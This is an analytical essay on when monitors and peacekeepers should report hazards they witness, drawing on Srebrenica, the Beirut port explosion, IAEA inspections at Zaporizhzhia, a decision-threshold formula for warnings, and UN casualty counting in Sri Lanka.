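The Dutch peacekeepers at Srebrenica had much less influence over the Bosnian Serbs than Serbia did, but they were a few metres from the victims. The UN force commander had estimated that it would take about 34,000 extra troops to deter attacks on all the Bosnian safe areas through strength. The Security Council chose a "light option" of around 7,600, backed by the threat of air power. When the town fell on 11 July 1995, about 25,000 people fled to the base of the Dutch battalion, known as Dutchbat. About 5,000 of them got inside the compound, and the rest stayed next to it in an area the soldiers had cordoned off.

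Over the next two days the Bosnian Serbs bused the women and children away and separated the men, most of whom they later killed. Dutch soldiers guided the refugees to the buses in groups. On 13 July the deputy commander had his staff list the men in the compound, faxed the 251 names to national and international authorities, and told the Bosnian Serbs he had done so. About 70 men refused to give their names because they feared the list would bring them trouble instead of protection.

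An association of relatives, the Mothers of Srebrenica, sued the Netherlands for failing to protect the men. The courts first had to decide whether Dutchbat's acts counted as those of the UN or the Netherlands. According to the Supreme Court of the Netherlands' *Dutch State bears very limited liability in 'Mothers of Srebrenica' case* (2019), the battalion was operating under UN responsibility before the evacuation, so its conduct in that period counted as the UN's and the Dutch state could not be liable for the fall of the town. Once the UN and the Dutch government had jointly decided on the evacuation, the Netherlands had effective control over what its soldiers did.

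From the evening of 12 July, Dutchbat knew that men the Bosnian Serbs separated from their families were at real risk of abuse and execution. The Supreme Court nevertheless found that the soldiers did no wrong by continuing to guide refugees from the area outside the compound. The men there had nowhere to hide, and the Bosnian Serbs would have taken them even if the soldiers had stopped helping. The guidance also kept women and children from being trampled in the rush for the buses. Two years earlier, the Hague Court of Appeal had held that forming the refugees into groups was wrongful because it made separating the men easier, although it too thought the men would have died anyway.

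The Supreme Court reached a different result for about 350 men inside the compound, because the Bosnian Serbs could not see them and did not know they were there. Dutchbat could have offered these men the choice to stay but did not. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) summarises the Court of Appeal's finding that the soldiers had enough time and control to explain the danger, and that the men would have stayed if they had known what Dutchbat knew. On that account, withholding information was part of what the soldiers did wrong.

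Staying would probably not have saved the men. The Supreme Court thought that the Bosnian Serbs would almost certainly have found them during an inspection and done everything they could to get them out, and that Dutchbat had little chance of effective international support. The Hague Court of Appeal's *The Netherlands partially liable for losses of Mothers of Srebrenica* (2017) had put the men's chance of escape at 30 per cent. The Supreme Court put it at 10 per cent, so the state must pay the men's relatives 10 per cent of their losses. That figure is an estimate of the chance Dutchbat took from the men, not of the Netherlands' share of the blame for their deaths.

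The Dutch courts and the ICJ applied different law and treated hopeless efforts differently. In the case of the men outside the compound, the Supreme Court accepted as a reason for finding no wrong that stopping would have achieved nothing. The ICJ had refused Serbia that excuse. The Dutch approach to compensation was more generous because it paid for a small lost chance, whereas the ICJ had required proof that action would have prevented the genocide. The Dutch judges relied on ordinary rules about wrongful acts and on the right to life. The Court of Appeal had held that the convention's duty to prevent genocide was not specific enough for a national court to apply in a citizen's claim against the state.

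The Dutch government accepted the verdict. RNZ (2019) reported that states are rarely held responsible for failures in UN peacekeeping.

### The school in Kigali

A Belgian case also depended on who had been in charge. At the start of the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, some 2,000 people took refuge at the École Technique Officielle (ETO), a Kigali school where Belgian UN peacekeepers were based. The peacekeepers left on 11 April, and militiamen and soldiers killed most of the refugees soon afterwards.

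In 2010 a Brussels court of first instance held that the decision to leave was Belgium's, not the UN's, which opened the way to holding Belgium responsible. An appeal court reversed that judgment in 2018, so the case gives little support for suing a state over its peacekeepers. Even the first judgment concerned armed peacekeepers whose presence had drawn people to the school and who then left them there. A monitor who had only watched the school from outside would have been in a very different legal position.

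### Why the UN stays out of court

When a court attributes peacekeepers' conduct to the UN, the victims usually have nobody to sue. A 1946 convention on the UN's privileges and immunities gives it immunity from national courts. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld that immunity in 2012, when the Mothers of Srebrenica tried to sue the UN. The European Court of Human Rights found that the Dutch ruling did not violate their right to a fair hearing. The usual justification is that governments could otherwise use their own courts to interfere with the UN's work.

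Immunity would matter less if victims could complain elsewhere. White (2020), in *In Search of Due Diligence Obligations in UN Peacekeeping Operations*, notes that the UN's agreements with host countries promise claims commissions, but that the UN has never set one up. The UN also relied on immunity after Nepalese peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti. White blames the UN for failing to have them screened and to ensure proper sanitation in their camp. The UN has accepted only moral responsibility to the victims.

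In 2019 the US Supreme Court refused absolute immunity to the International Finance Corporation, a World Bank body that had financed a power station in India. White thinks the consequences for the UN are unclear, because the 1946 convention gives it stronger protection. A lower court later upheld the corporation's immunity in the same case anyway, because the claim had too little connection with the United States.

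Immunity keeps the UN out of court, but the UN may still have broken the law. White argues that the UN owes due diligence wherever it deploys peacekeepers, because it is a legal person in its own right and the ICJ has said that general rules of international law bind international organisations. Those rules include customary human rights law, which binds without a treaty. White thinks this law requires the UN to protect people within its power as well as to avoid abusing them. The UN would be responsible if it manifestly failed to take measures it had the power to take.

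The legal scholar Jan Klabbers is sceptical that the UN has significant obligations of this kind. He compares the UN to a bystander who sees a child drowning and is liable only if he had a legal obligation to act and was in a position to do so. White replies that a UN force on the ground puts the organisation in a position to act. This addresses the second condition but does not show that the UN has a legal obligation to act.

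White bases the obligation on customary human rights law, but concedes that it is uncertain whether this law includes positive duties to protect people. His case is strongest for peacekeepers who can arrest, detain or use force, because they exercise some of the powers of a government. The two officers outside the depot have none of those powers, so a court that accepted White's whole argument could still decide that the traders were never within the UN's power.

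### The observer who only kept quiet

Several Dutchbat soldiers at Srebrenica saw Bosnian Serbs commit war crimes between 10 and 13 July. The battalion's commander told his UN superiors about nine bodies that one of his officers had found. He also claimed to have reported an execution, but the courts did not find that established. Dutchbat reported none of the other crimes until after the evacuation. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands lists this failure to report among the facts of the case, but it ordered compensation for the failure to offer 350 men the choice to stay in the compound. If the soldiers had controlled no compound and had only watched from a hill, the relatives would have had a much weaker claim.

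Nollkaemper thinks international law generally treats bystanders this way. A state that exercises authority over people abroad may have to protect them, but only as far as that authority reaches. He considers it much harder to argue that the Netherlands owed protection to all the men the Bosnian Serbs killed than to those it sent out of its compound. States without such authority may protest, and there may be good moral grounds for blaming those that do not, but the law seldom makes any one of them responsible for staying silent.

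Some observers have specific legal duties to speak. The US directive on endangered persons binds intelligence agencies, some countries require auditors to report certain findings, and a few recent statutes deal with hazards from AI. None of these rules would help the market traders. The two officers' clearest formal obligations come from their mandate and their orders. An inspector who breaks her promise of secrecy to warn someone cannot rely on a general legal duty to rescue as her defence.

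## Reading the mandate

A monitor that has found a hazard can put four questions to its mandate:

1. What must I report?
2. To whom must I report it?
3. What may I do myself?
4. What am I forbidden to say?

The answers are rarely all in one document. A Security Council resolution may set a UN mission's purpose and leave the rest to guidelines, standing orders and the agreement with the host state. The two officers outside the depot would mainly have to consult their guidelines.

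### What the two officers would find

The United Nations guidelines for military observers list many things to report, from ceasefire violations and the movements of armed groups to sexual violence and the return of refugees. The model forms include details as small as writing on walls, in case it gives early warning of trouble. It is less clear whether the list covers a badly kept army depot. One passage covers areas "contaminated by explosive hazards" that impede the mission's mandate, and shells in an army's own store arguably neither contaminate an area nor impede the mandate. Another passage lets observers verify the presence of explosive hazards without that condition. The daily report also has a heading for any other information, and the force commander can add any reporting task. An officer who wants to report the shells can therefore do so under the guidelines, but one who would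 rather not could also find grounds in them for leaving the shells out.

The officers' report goes to the leader of the observer teams in their sector, then to the observers' cell at force headquarters, the chief military observer and the force commander. The UN's sector headquarters normally does not command the observers. This arrangement is meant to give the force commander "unfiltered information and raw data", which should help a report about the shells arrive in the officers' own words.

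Observers may also talk to people outside the mission. Their work includes liaison with the host army, local officials, aid organisations and community groups, some of it in casual conversation on patrol. In the model flash report, the box for action taken is already filled in with a statement that the mission will follow up through its liaison with the parties. Telling the depot's commander about the cooking fire is therefore ordinary work for an observer.

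The officers may negotiate with the commander and ask for an explosives expert. They may use force only in self-defence, even in the rare missions where the head of UN peacekeeping has allowed observers to carry weapons.

The hardest question is what observers are forbidden to say. Under the guidelines, they must never photograph victims of sexual violence, and must consider whether talking to villagers could make the villagers a target. For other restrictions, the guidelines refer observers to separate UN regulations for experts on mission, which forbid passing on unpublished official information except in the normal course of duty or with the Secretary-General's authorisation. Much depends on what counts as the normal course of duty. Telling the traders to keep away from the wall could pass as community liaison, but calling a newspaper about the depot would be much harder to defend.

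### Peacekeepers with authority to protect

Mandates often allow armed peacekeepers to do more. By 2016, about 98% of UN peacekeepers were serving in missions with a mandate to protect civilians, according to *Protection Is Not an Option — It’s an Obligation* (Boyce, 2016), a speech to military lawyers on behalf of the advocacy group Refugees International.

Peacekeepers may also witness an attack on civilians without clear instructions for responding to it. In August 2000 the United Nations published the report of a panel on peace operations chaired by the Algerian diplomat Lakhdar Brahimi. It proposed that UN soldiers and police who see someone attacking civilians be presumed to have the authority to intervene, within their means. Officials usually assume they lack authority for an act unless they find it granted, and the Brahimi report reverses that assumption. It does so partly because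 the inquiry into the Rwandan genocide had pointed out that the mere presence of a UN operation leads people to expect protection, which is close to the argument from reliance.

The panel was wary of promising too much, because hundreds of thousands of civilians in the mission areas of the time were exposed to violence and UN forces could have protected only a small fraction of them. The panel therefore wanted any mission with a protection mandate to get the resources to carry it out. It also criticized the Security Council's habit of reaching agreement through vague wording, which different parts of a mission may interpret differently. It preferred that the Council not send a mission into danger with unclear instructions.

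Boyce also notes that governments that lend troops to the UN often attach "caveats", national limits on what their soldiers may do, and that some have countermanded a UN commander in the field. A UN official told him that a force commander is really a "Force Coordinator". Two soldiers at the same checkpoint may therefore be allowed to do different things, and the Council's resolution may not state either soldier's limits.

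Even an unambiguous instruction to protect civilians omits details that a mission has to find out for itself. In Bentiu, in South Sudan, more than 60,000 people were sheltering in a UN base, and everyone assumed that they would stay inside. The mission eventually discovered that women and girls had to leave the base to collect firewood for cooking, and it organised patrols to accompany them.

The reasoning behind the Brahimi presumption bears on what the two officers may say, although the presumption does not directly apply to them. They are unarmed, a cooking fire is not violence, and the panel's recommendation concerned troops and police. But if a peacekeeper is presumed to be allowed to shoot at an attacker, it would be strange to insist that he needs written permission to shout a warning. Almost any monitor can speak up, and doing so leaves other people free to decide what to do.

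### The *Rhosus* arrives in Beirut

The ammonium nitrate that exploded in the port of Beirut on 4 August 2020 had reached Lebanon by sea, through waters that the Maritime Task Force of UNIFIL, the UN peacekeeping mission in Lebanon, was helping to monitor. Under Security Council Resolution 1701, the task force had helped the Lebanese navy keep out illegal arms since October 2006. According to a German Bundestag document, it had about 1,000 of UNIFIL's 11,000 troops in April 2013. It was supposed to help secure the sea border while training the Lebanese forces to monitor the coast themselves.

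The *Rhosus*, a Moldovan-flagged cargo ship, left Batumi in Georgia in September 2013 for Beira in Mozambique, carrying 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate, according to the BBC's *Beirut explosion*. It docked in Beirut in November. Lawyers for the crew said it stopped there because of technical problems. The captain said he stopped for extra cargo to pay for passage through the Suez Canal, according to Israel Hayom's *Lebanon's leaders were warned in July about explosives at port*. A Lebanese government record, *Ministry of Public Works and Transport Ship Inspection and Report*, supports his account of the extra cargo. The first truck the crew put on top of a hold dented the hatch cover, and the captain stopped the loading. Inspectors visited on 25 November, and the authorities seized the ship as unsafe. Human Rights Watch's *They Killed Us from the Inside* (2021) questions whether Mozambique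 was ever the real destination.

In its public replies about the *Rhosus*, UNIFIL described its usual procedure but not what happened when the ship approached. Its spokesperson, Andrea Tenenti, explained the procedure in an interview that This is Beirut reported in 2023. UNIFIL's task force hails an incoming ship by contacting the crew and checking their answers against the details of the ship and its cargo submitted to public maritime databases. If something is missing or does not match, or if nobody was expecting the ship that day, the task force may refer it to the Lebanese authorities. The navy, customs or another agency then decides whether to board it. Tenenti said Lebanon had never asked the task force to inspect a ship, so it had never physically inspected one.

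By January 2020, UNIFIL had hailed 100,000 ships, about twenty a day, and referred more than 14,400 of them, or about one in seven (UNIFIL, 2020). The best guess is that someone in the task force asked the crew of the *Rhosus* a few routine questions. It is not publicly known whether the answers led to a referral.

### What the task force could have known

Hailing reveals only what a ship has declared, and the Lebanese records conflict about what the *Rhosus* declared. *November 16, 2013 Rhosus’s Transit Manifest Attachment*, a letter from the ship's agent to customs, lists 2,755.5 tonnes of high-density ammonium nitrate in transit. A customs official later wrote, in *April 1, 2014, customs investigation for not listing Ammonium Nitrate*, that the agent's notice of arrival had named the chemical. But the online archive that holds these papers says, in its comment on *November 16, 2013 Rhosus’s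 Notice and Recognition Form submitted to port authoritie*, that the original copy of the notice does not mention it. Customs also complained to the agent, in *Letter Noting Rhosus’s Unified List Does Not List Ammonium Nitrate*, that another arrival document did not specify the cargo. All these papers passed between the agent and Lebanese offices, so they do not show what information a UNIFIL officer had.

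Suppose he had known that the ship was carrying 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate to Mozambique. Farmers use ammonium nitrate as fertiliser, and a ship carrying it past Lebanon would not obviously be smuggling arms into the country. According to Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon* (2021), Lebanese law treats it as material for explosives if its nitrogen content exceeds 33.5%, in which case the army must approve the import. Customs told the army command in February 2016, more than two years after the ship arrived, that this cargo had tested at 34.7%.

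The cargo was also less dangerous to Beirut at sea than it later became on land. In October 2014, port authorities moved it into hangar 12, a warehouse a few hundred metres from homes, and kept it there beside flammable goods for nearly six years. An officer who hailed the ship in November 2013 could have learned that it carried something dangerous, but he could hardly have foreseen how the cargo would be stored.

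He would also have learned little later through UNIFIL's procedure. In a statement published by Sawt Beirut, the mission said that it had no involvement after referring a ship. Tenenti later said that the task force learns something about inspection results, but nothing about the nature of the materials unless they violate Resolution 1701. So if the task force had referred the *Rhosus* and Lebanese inspectors had found a lawful cargo of ammonium nitrate, they would probably never have told UNIFIL what the cargo was.

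### The accusations against UNIFIL

Two weeks after the explosion, a Lebanese newspaper reported that the customs chief, Badri Daher, had told the investigating judge that UNIFIL inspected the *Rhosus* in 2013. Al Bawaba's *In 2013 The UN Cleared The Ship's Cargo That Exploded in Beirut Recently* (2020) stated the claim as fact in its headline. The claim came from one newspaper's account of what a suspect said under interrogation, and the judge had Daher arrested that same day.

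The Jerusalem Post, citing the BBC, reported that the Lebanese Bar Association alleged in November 2021 that UNIFIL's naval task force had not checked the ship properly. According to Naharnet's *UNIFIL Dismisses 'Unsubstantiated Allegations' about Port Blast Case*, a television channel had also mentioned the force in a report on the explosion. Tenenti, speaking for UNIFIL, rejected the allegations. In LBCI's *Tenetti* (2021), he said that UNIFIL had given the Lebanese courts all the help its mandate required and would not comment on the explosion during a judicial investigation.

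The former defence minister Yaacoub Sarraf revived the matter in 2023. He claimed that the task force had a duty to check any shipment, and that its report on the cargo differed from one by TGS Spectrum, which This is Beirut describes as the transport company. He also posted a document about the shipment with the word "Explosives" highlighted, and said of those he was accusing, "They were well aware that these were explosives". Tenenti answered that Lebanon is sovereign and that only its authorities can decide whether to inspect a ship or let it dock.

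Sarraf's argument about the duty to inspect is weak. Tenenti stated that Lebanon had never asked for help with inspections. According to a later Bundestag document, Lebanon first invited UNIFIL to take part in port inspections in 2025, so UNIFIL can't have been routinely inspecting cargo in 2013. UNIFIL attended eight inspections from 22 January 2025, and nobody found anything illicit.

His claim about knowledge is harder to dismiss. If the task force did write a report on the *Rhosus*, and the report named the cargo, someone in UNIFIL knew that ammonium nitrate was heading for Beirut. The highlighted word does not prove this, because it does not show who read the document or when. Tenenti did not rule it out either, because he explained what the task force was allowed to do to a ship, while Sarraf was also asking what its officers had learned. UNIFIL has good reason not to comment on evidence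 in a criminal investigation, but until it or a court publishes the task force's records, outsiders cannot establish whether anyone in UNIFIL knew.

### What Lebanese officials knew

The evidence about Lebanese officials is much better. Human Rights Watch collected more than 100 documents, including correspondence between ministries, judges and the security services, and interviewed several of the people involved. The table lists some of its findings.

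| When | Who | What they knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2014 | Joseph Skaf, a customs colonel | The cargo was explosive and threatened public safety | Warned other customs officials |
| April to June 2014 | The director of land and maritime transport | The harbour master had reported the cargo, and the captain's lawyers had sent his office 16 pages on earlier ammonium nitrate disasters | Asked the state's lawyers to arrange a sale, mentioning only the danger of the ship sinking |
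| October 2014 to March 2018 | Nehme Brax, a customs official | The cargo could ignite, and the port could not store it safely | Warned of the danger at least four times |
| December 2014 to December 2017 | Customs directors | The cargo was still in the port | Wrote at least six times to judges, who replied that they had no jurisdiction |
| February to April 2016 | The army command | The nitrogen content brought the cargo under the army's responsibility | Said it had no need of the material and suggested selling or re-exporting it |
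| June to July 2020 | Hassan Diab, the prime minister | State Security had told him of the material by phone, and then in writing | Cancelled a visit to the port and forwarded the report to two ministries |

The explosion killed 218 people and wounded 7,000. Human Rights Watch concludes that several Lebanese authorities were at least criminally negligent, and that some officials foresaw the risk of deaths and tacitly accepted it. No court had confirmed these legal judgements when Human Rights Watch published them. The letters are stronger evidence because they show who received a warning and when.

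President Michel Aoun received a written report from the State Security agency on 21 July 2020, two weeks before the explosion. He told reporters afterwards that he had ordered the secretary general of the defence council to do what was necessary. "I have no authority to deal with the port directly," he said, as reported by Israel Hayom. He added that he had not known how dangerous the material was.

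The evidence about what Aoun read is mixed. An unnamed security official told Reuters that he had warned the president and prime minister that the chemicals could destroy Beirut, but Reuters had not seen the letter. Human Rights Watch did see State Security's report, which called the material highly explosive but left out a chemist's warning that a fire would have "catastrophic consequences" for the port. Aoun may therefore have read something less alarming than the first news stories suggested.

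His claim that he lacked authority is weaker. He could not give orders to the harbour master, but he chaired the Higher Defence Council and could call a meeting of it by himself, which would have brought together the people who could. The interior minister and the head of General Security, another security agency, also admitted that they had known about the cargo, and said they had not acted because it was outside their jurisdiction. Unlike UNIFIL, these men were not external monitors but held high office in the state that controlled the port. Monitors often make the same excuse, and it fails for a similar reason, because someone who has no power to empty a warehouse may still be able to ask the responsible person every day whether it has been emptied.

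### Whether a limit on action is also a limit on speech

Suppose an officer of the task force heard the full description of the cargo in November 2013, knew that ammonium nitrate can explode, and worried about a worn-out ship carrying so much of it into a city port. His job was to look for illegal arms, which did not include this cargo. Should he have told anyone?

There are good reasons for a monitor to keep to its subject. The host state agreed to the task force for a particular purpose. If naval officers start commenting on fertiliser, then leaky hulls and untaxed cigarettes, the government may feel that they are inspecting more than it agreed to, and may narrow their access. An officer trained in arms smuggling may also be a poor judge of chemicals. With twenty ships a day to hail, he will miss a good deal if he looks for every kind of problem.

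The least obvious reason is that the port may rely on checks the monitor isn't making. A monitor that sometimes mentions unsafe cargo will seem to be checking for it, so the port may take its silence about the next ship to mean that the cargo is safe. Never commenting on safety at least avoids this misunderstanding.

Under its mandate, the task force could not board ships uninvited because that decision belonged to Lebanon. Telling the Lebanese navy about a dangerous cargo would have left the decision with Lebanon and given it better information for making it. Sovereignty therefore explains why UNIFIL did not open the holds of the *Rhosus*, but not why it kept quiet to Lebanon, if it did.

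The officer also had a way to report what he had heard. The task force was already referring thousands of ships to the Lebanese authorities, so he could have added a sentence to a routine message. A limit on subject matter defines what a monitor has to look for. It excused the officer from investigating every ship's fertiliser, but gave him no reason to ignore what he had already heard.

The worry about the host's consent is much weaker when the host is the one the monitor tells. A government may resent a monitor that publishes its safety failures, but it has little reason to complain if the monitor tells it privately that its port is about to receive 2,750 tonnes of a chemical that can explode. The worry about expertise is a reason to describe the cargo and leave the assessment to a chemist. To address the worry about reliance, the officer can explain that the task force does not check cargo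 for safety and learned of this shipment by chance. A port authority should be able to understand that, though some misunderstandings may remain.

A limit on a monitor's actions does not by itself restrict what it may say, particularly to its own superiors and the party in control. A monitor needs a separate reason to stay silent, and might have one if the parties agreed to restrict what it could say, as when the Red Cross gains entry to prisons by promising confidentiality. In its public explanations, UNIFIL mentions no such agreement with Lebanon about dangerous cargo. It says that the task force could not board ships uninvited, did not authorise entry to ports and had no role after a referral.

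The imagined officer ought to have passed the information on, even if he expected nobody to listen. The International Court of Justice likewise refused to let Serbia argue that its efforts to prevent genocide would have been useless. But it would be unfair to infer that the officer's warning would have saved Beirut. Lebanese customs officers were warning one another within three months of the ship's arrival, and a warning from UNIFIL would have been one more among those that senior officials ignored for six years. If the officer did keep silent, his silence was a minor reason why the cargo was still in the port in 2020.

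If the officer had visited the port in 2018 and seen the sacks in hangar 12, he would have had a far more serious hazard to report. Nothing public suggests that anyone from UNIFIL did see them. The Lebanese authorities already knew about the hazard, so another referral to them would probably have achieved very little, and he would have needed a way to report it to someone above them.

### Inspectors with a route upward

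The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has a route for reporting violations in its founding treaty. Under Article XII of its Statute, inspectors who find that a state has broken its undertakings on the use of nuclear material must report this to the Director General, who must send the report to the 35-member Board of Governors. If the Board finds non-compliance, it must call on the state to correct it and report the matter to all the agency's members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. Because the host state accepted this possibility in advance, inspectors do not have to decide whether reporting it to others would be disloyal.

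However, this route is for non-compliance, and a serious hazard may not involve any. Russian forces seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in March 2022, and the IAEA stationed a team there that September. The main danger was an accident caused by the fighting, not the diversion of uranium into bombs. The Director General, Rafael Grossi, still took that danger to the Security Council. In May 2023 he asked both sides to observe five principles, which included not firing at or from the plant and not storing heavy weapons there.

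Two months later the team saw anti-personnel mines between the plant's inner and outer fences. It had no power to remove them, and landmines are outside the usual work of nuclear inspectors. The IAEA made the finding public. Grossi said that the mines were inconsistent with the agency's safety standards and put more pressure on the plant's staff, but that a detonation should not affect the nuclear safety systems. The statement covered only what the agency's staff had seen and were competent to judge. The team still depended on the Russian soldiers for access, and had been waiting for weeks to see the roofs of the reactor buildings.

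## Judging whether the information is good enough

The two officers saw the shells themselves, but monitors often learn of a hazard from somebody else. Suppose the monthly inspector finds the depot locked, and the sentry won't let her in until next week. A baker in the market tells her that his cousin, a soldier, has seen leaking shells stacked beside a stove.

The story's credibility depends mostly on her sources: whether the cousin has been inside the depot, whether the baker repeats him accurately, and whether either has a grudge against the commander. She must also consider how many people an explosion would kill, how soon it could happen, and whether telling anyone would change anything. The UN commander in Rwanda had to make a similar judgement about a single informant. US intelligence agencies have a duty to warn only when their information is "credible and specific".

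### A rule for when to speak

Suppose the inspector could put numbers on all this. Let p be the chance that the hazard is real, meaning here that the shells will explode on a market day unless someone acts. Let q be the chance that speaking averts the harm, and L the loss if nothing averts it. Speaking has a cost c whether or not the story is true, and an extra cost f if it is false. She should speak when the expected gain is greater than the expected cost:

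p·q·L > c + (1 − p)·f

To find out how sure she must be, multiply out the right-hand side, which gives c + f − pf, and then add pf to both sides. The condition becomes p(qL + f) > c + f, so she should speak whenever p is above the threshold

p* = (c + f) / (qL + f)

Suppose 200 people would die, and there is a one-in-five chance that the traders would believe her and stay away. The harms c and f must also be measured in lives. If speaking carried a 1-in-1,000 risk that the army would end an inspection scheme that was going to save 100 lives, c would be 0.1. If a false alarm carried a 1-in-100 risk of a panic that killed 50 people, f would be 0.5. The threshold is then 0.6 divided by 40.5, or about 1.5 per cent, so she should pass on the baker's story even if she thinks it has only a 2 per cent chance of being true.

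Now suppose she has raised the alarm before and nothing happened, so the chance that the traders will listen has dropped to one in twenty. The threshold becomes 0.6 divided by 10.5, or about 5.7 per cent, and the same story is no longer good enough.

The time until a possible explosion has no symbol of its own, but it affects how long she can spend checking. If the explosion is a month away, she can wait for the sentry to let her in next week. If it could come tonight, she has to decide based on what the baker told her.

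The formula gives an odd result when a warning would achieve so little that c is greater than qL. The threshold then rises above 100 per cent, so an inspector should keep quiet even if she is certain. But several warnings may succeed where one would fail, as the judges pointed out in Serbia's case, so an inspector who thinks her own warning is useless should estimate q for everyone who might speak up with her.

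A threshold of 1.5 per cent also has a drawback, which is that only about one in 67 of the stories that just reach it would be true. If every false alarm makes the next warning less effective, f should include that future damage. In the example, the fall in q from 0.2 to 0.05 would lead to 30 more deaths the next time 200 people were in danger. If a single false alarm did that much damage, and there were a 10 per cent chance of a next time, f would rise from 0.5 to 3.5 and the threshold to about 8.3 per cent. The right threshold therefore depends a good deal on whether people really do stop listening after false alarms.

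### Evidence on false alarms

The best evidence comes from American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) ran a regression on tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 and found that tornadoes did more harm where residents had recently had more false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in an area's false-alarm ratio went with 12 to 29 per cent more expected deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more expected injuries.

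The inspector's drop in credibility has an effect of about that size. When her warnings work one time in five, a hazard that threatens 200 people kills 160 on average. When they work one time in twenty, it kills 190, or 19 per cent more. The match is weak evidence, since tornadoes and ammunition depots have little in common, but it suggests that the example isn't wildly pessimistic.

Surveys disagree about whether the false-alarm ratio predicts how people respond to warnings. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports four surveys covering 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States. The residents thought tornado warnings were more accurate than they are, and their beliefs about the local false-alarm ratio were unrelated to the actual ratio. The actual ratio in a county did not predict whether people took protective action. Surprisingly, people who believed that false alarms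 were common were more likely to take shelter. Other surveys have found that the actual ratio does predict how people respond.

Simmons and Sutter counted deaths and injuries, which matter most, but had to infer that people had stopped responding. Lim and colleagues asked people directly, but people may misreport what they do in a storm. It seems that false alarms can do some harm, and that a monitor who stays silent purely to protect her credibility is relying on an effect of uncertain size.

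Tornado forecasters have made the same trade-off, raising fewer false alarms but becoming more likely to miss a tornado. Simmons told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, that they had adopted "a higher threshold for warning" without becoming more skilful. Simmons sees merit in the change.

Another worry is that a duty to report on thin evidence will swamp investigators, and child abuse laws offer a way to test this. All US states require certain professionals, such as teachers and doctors, to report suspected abuse, and about 18 extend the duty to every adult. Ho, Gross and Bettencourt (2017), in *Universal Mandatory Reporting Policies and the Odds of Identifying Child Physical Abuse*, compared states with and without a universal duty using national data on reports from 2013. States with a universal duty did not have higher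 rates of reports or of confirmed reports, and each report there was less likely to be confirmed. A comparison of states in a single year cannot show that the laws caused this, and investigators may fail to confirm abuse that did happen. Still, the study gives little support to the idea that requiring everyone to report will uncover more hazards. Monitors resemble the teachers and doctors more than the general public, since they have some training in what to look for.

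### What the formula leaves out

The traders may have a right to know about a danger to their lives, even if the expected harm of telling them slightly outweighs the expected benefit. But it would be unfair to the commander to accuse him publicly of criminal negligence on a 2 per cent chance that he is guilty, however many lives the accusation might be expected to save. The inspector can reduce the conflict by describing the reported hazard without blaming anyone for it.

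Promises fit the formula badly. If she counted her promise of secrecy as part of c, a large enough L would outweigh it, and many people think a promise binds more firmly than that.

In practice, she cannot reliably tell a 1 per cent chance from a 6 per cent chance, and the decision in the example depends on that difference. She might do better to estimate a range. If every estimate she finds believable is above the threshold, she should speak, and if they are all below it, she can keep quiet for now. If the range straddles the threshold, she has a good reason to find out more.

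The monitor may also fool herself, because she bears some of the consequences of speaking up. If she dreads an argument with the commander, she may decide that the baker is unreliable. It helps to write down how likely the story is to be true before thinking about what will happen if she repeats it.

### Counting the dead in Sri Lanka

In September 2008 the Sri Lankan government told the UN that it could no longer guarantee the safety of UN staff in the Wanni, the last area held by the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam (LTTE), a separatist armed group. The UN withdrew its international staff. Over the following months the army closed in on an area containing about 360,000 civilians. It shelled zones where the government had told people to gather for safety, while the LTTE placed weapons among civilians and shot people who tried to leave.

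The United Nations (2012) review of its own conduct, known as the Petrie report after the head of its panel, describes how UN staff counted the dead. At first nobody counted systematically. In January 2009 the army's advance trapped an aid convoy, and two international staff who stayed with it saw shells killing civilians around them. When they got back to Colombo, the capital, at the end of the month, they found that the UN had no procedure for using what they had seen. A few colleagues started compiling casualty reports on their own initiative. The UN's country team then made these colleagues a formal body, the Crisis Operations Group.

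The group collected reports from hospital staff, local officials, clergy and UN employees still in the Wanni. It contacted other sources about each reported death or injury and counted the casualty as verified only when three independent sources had confirmed it. Between January and May 2009 it received specific reports of 17,810 people killed and verified 7,737 of those deaths, or about 43 per cent. Colombo Telegraph gives a slightly lower count of 7,721.

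A test that requires three sources works best when few people are dying. As the shelling worsened, three sources became harder to find, and the group probably undercounted deaths most in May, when the fighting was at its worst. *Civilian deaths in Sri Lanka may have been vastly underestimated* (Los Angeles Times, 2011) reports that a panel of experts found credible allegations in 2011 that tens of thousands of civilians had died. The newspaper thought an exact number was unlikely ever to be established.

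On 7 February the UN's resident coordinator, its most senior official in the country, gave the government an early estimate that more than 1,000 civilians had died since 20 January. He wrote that the UN planned not to raise these specifics in public. The foreign minister rejected the figures and told the UN to re-examine its method. On 9 March UN officials told diplomats in Colombo of at least 2,683 deaths. They described the LTTE's abuses in detail but left out a sheet showing that government fire had reportedly caused a large majority of the casualties.

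That week the UN's human rights office drafted a public statement with casualty figures, and senior officials tried to soften it. The UN blacked out part of the discussion when it published the review, but TamilNet's *Blacked-out Portions of Charles Petrie's Report* (2015) reproduces the missing passages. At a meeting in New York on 12 March, the resident coordinator and several department heads would not endorse the numbers, which they called "not verified". The next day the Secretary-General's chief of staff asked the human rights office for "some dilution of tone and rigour in reference to numbers". The office published the statement anyway on 14 March, citing credible sources for more than 2,800 deaths. The government soon used the officials' doubts to discredit the statement.

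The officials had some grounds for caution. The resident coordinator wrote that the statistics gave as full a picture as anyone had, but that staff could not verify them as rigorously as in some other wars. In *From Sri Lanka Report, UN Outright Removed Over 5,000 Dead & Summary*, Lee published a sentence that the panel had cut from a late draft. It put the confirmed deaths in mid-March at 1,964. If that was right, the public figure of 2,800 included deaths that the group had not yet verified. But in the final review, the panel described the published numbers as based on verified casualties and gave nearly 3,000 verified deaths by 18 March. The panel may have cut the sentence because it was wrong.

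Even the lowest of these figures amounts to a catastrophe, and the panel concluded that the group had verified its information to a good standard. It also found that the UN had condemned the LTTE on evidence that staff had checked in the same way, so doubts about verification cannot explain why the UN said almost nothing about the other side.

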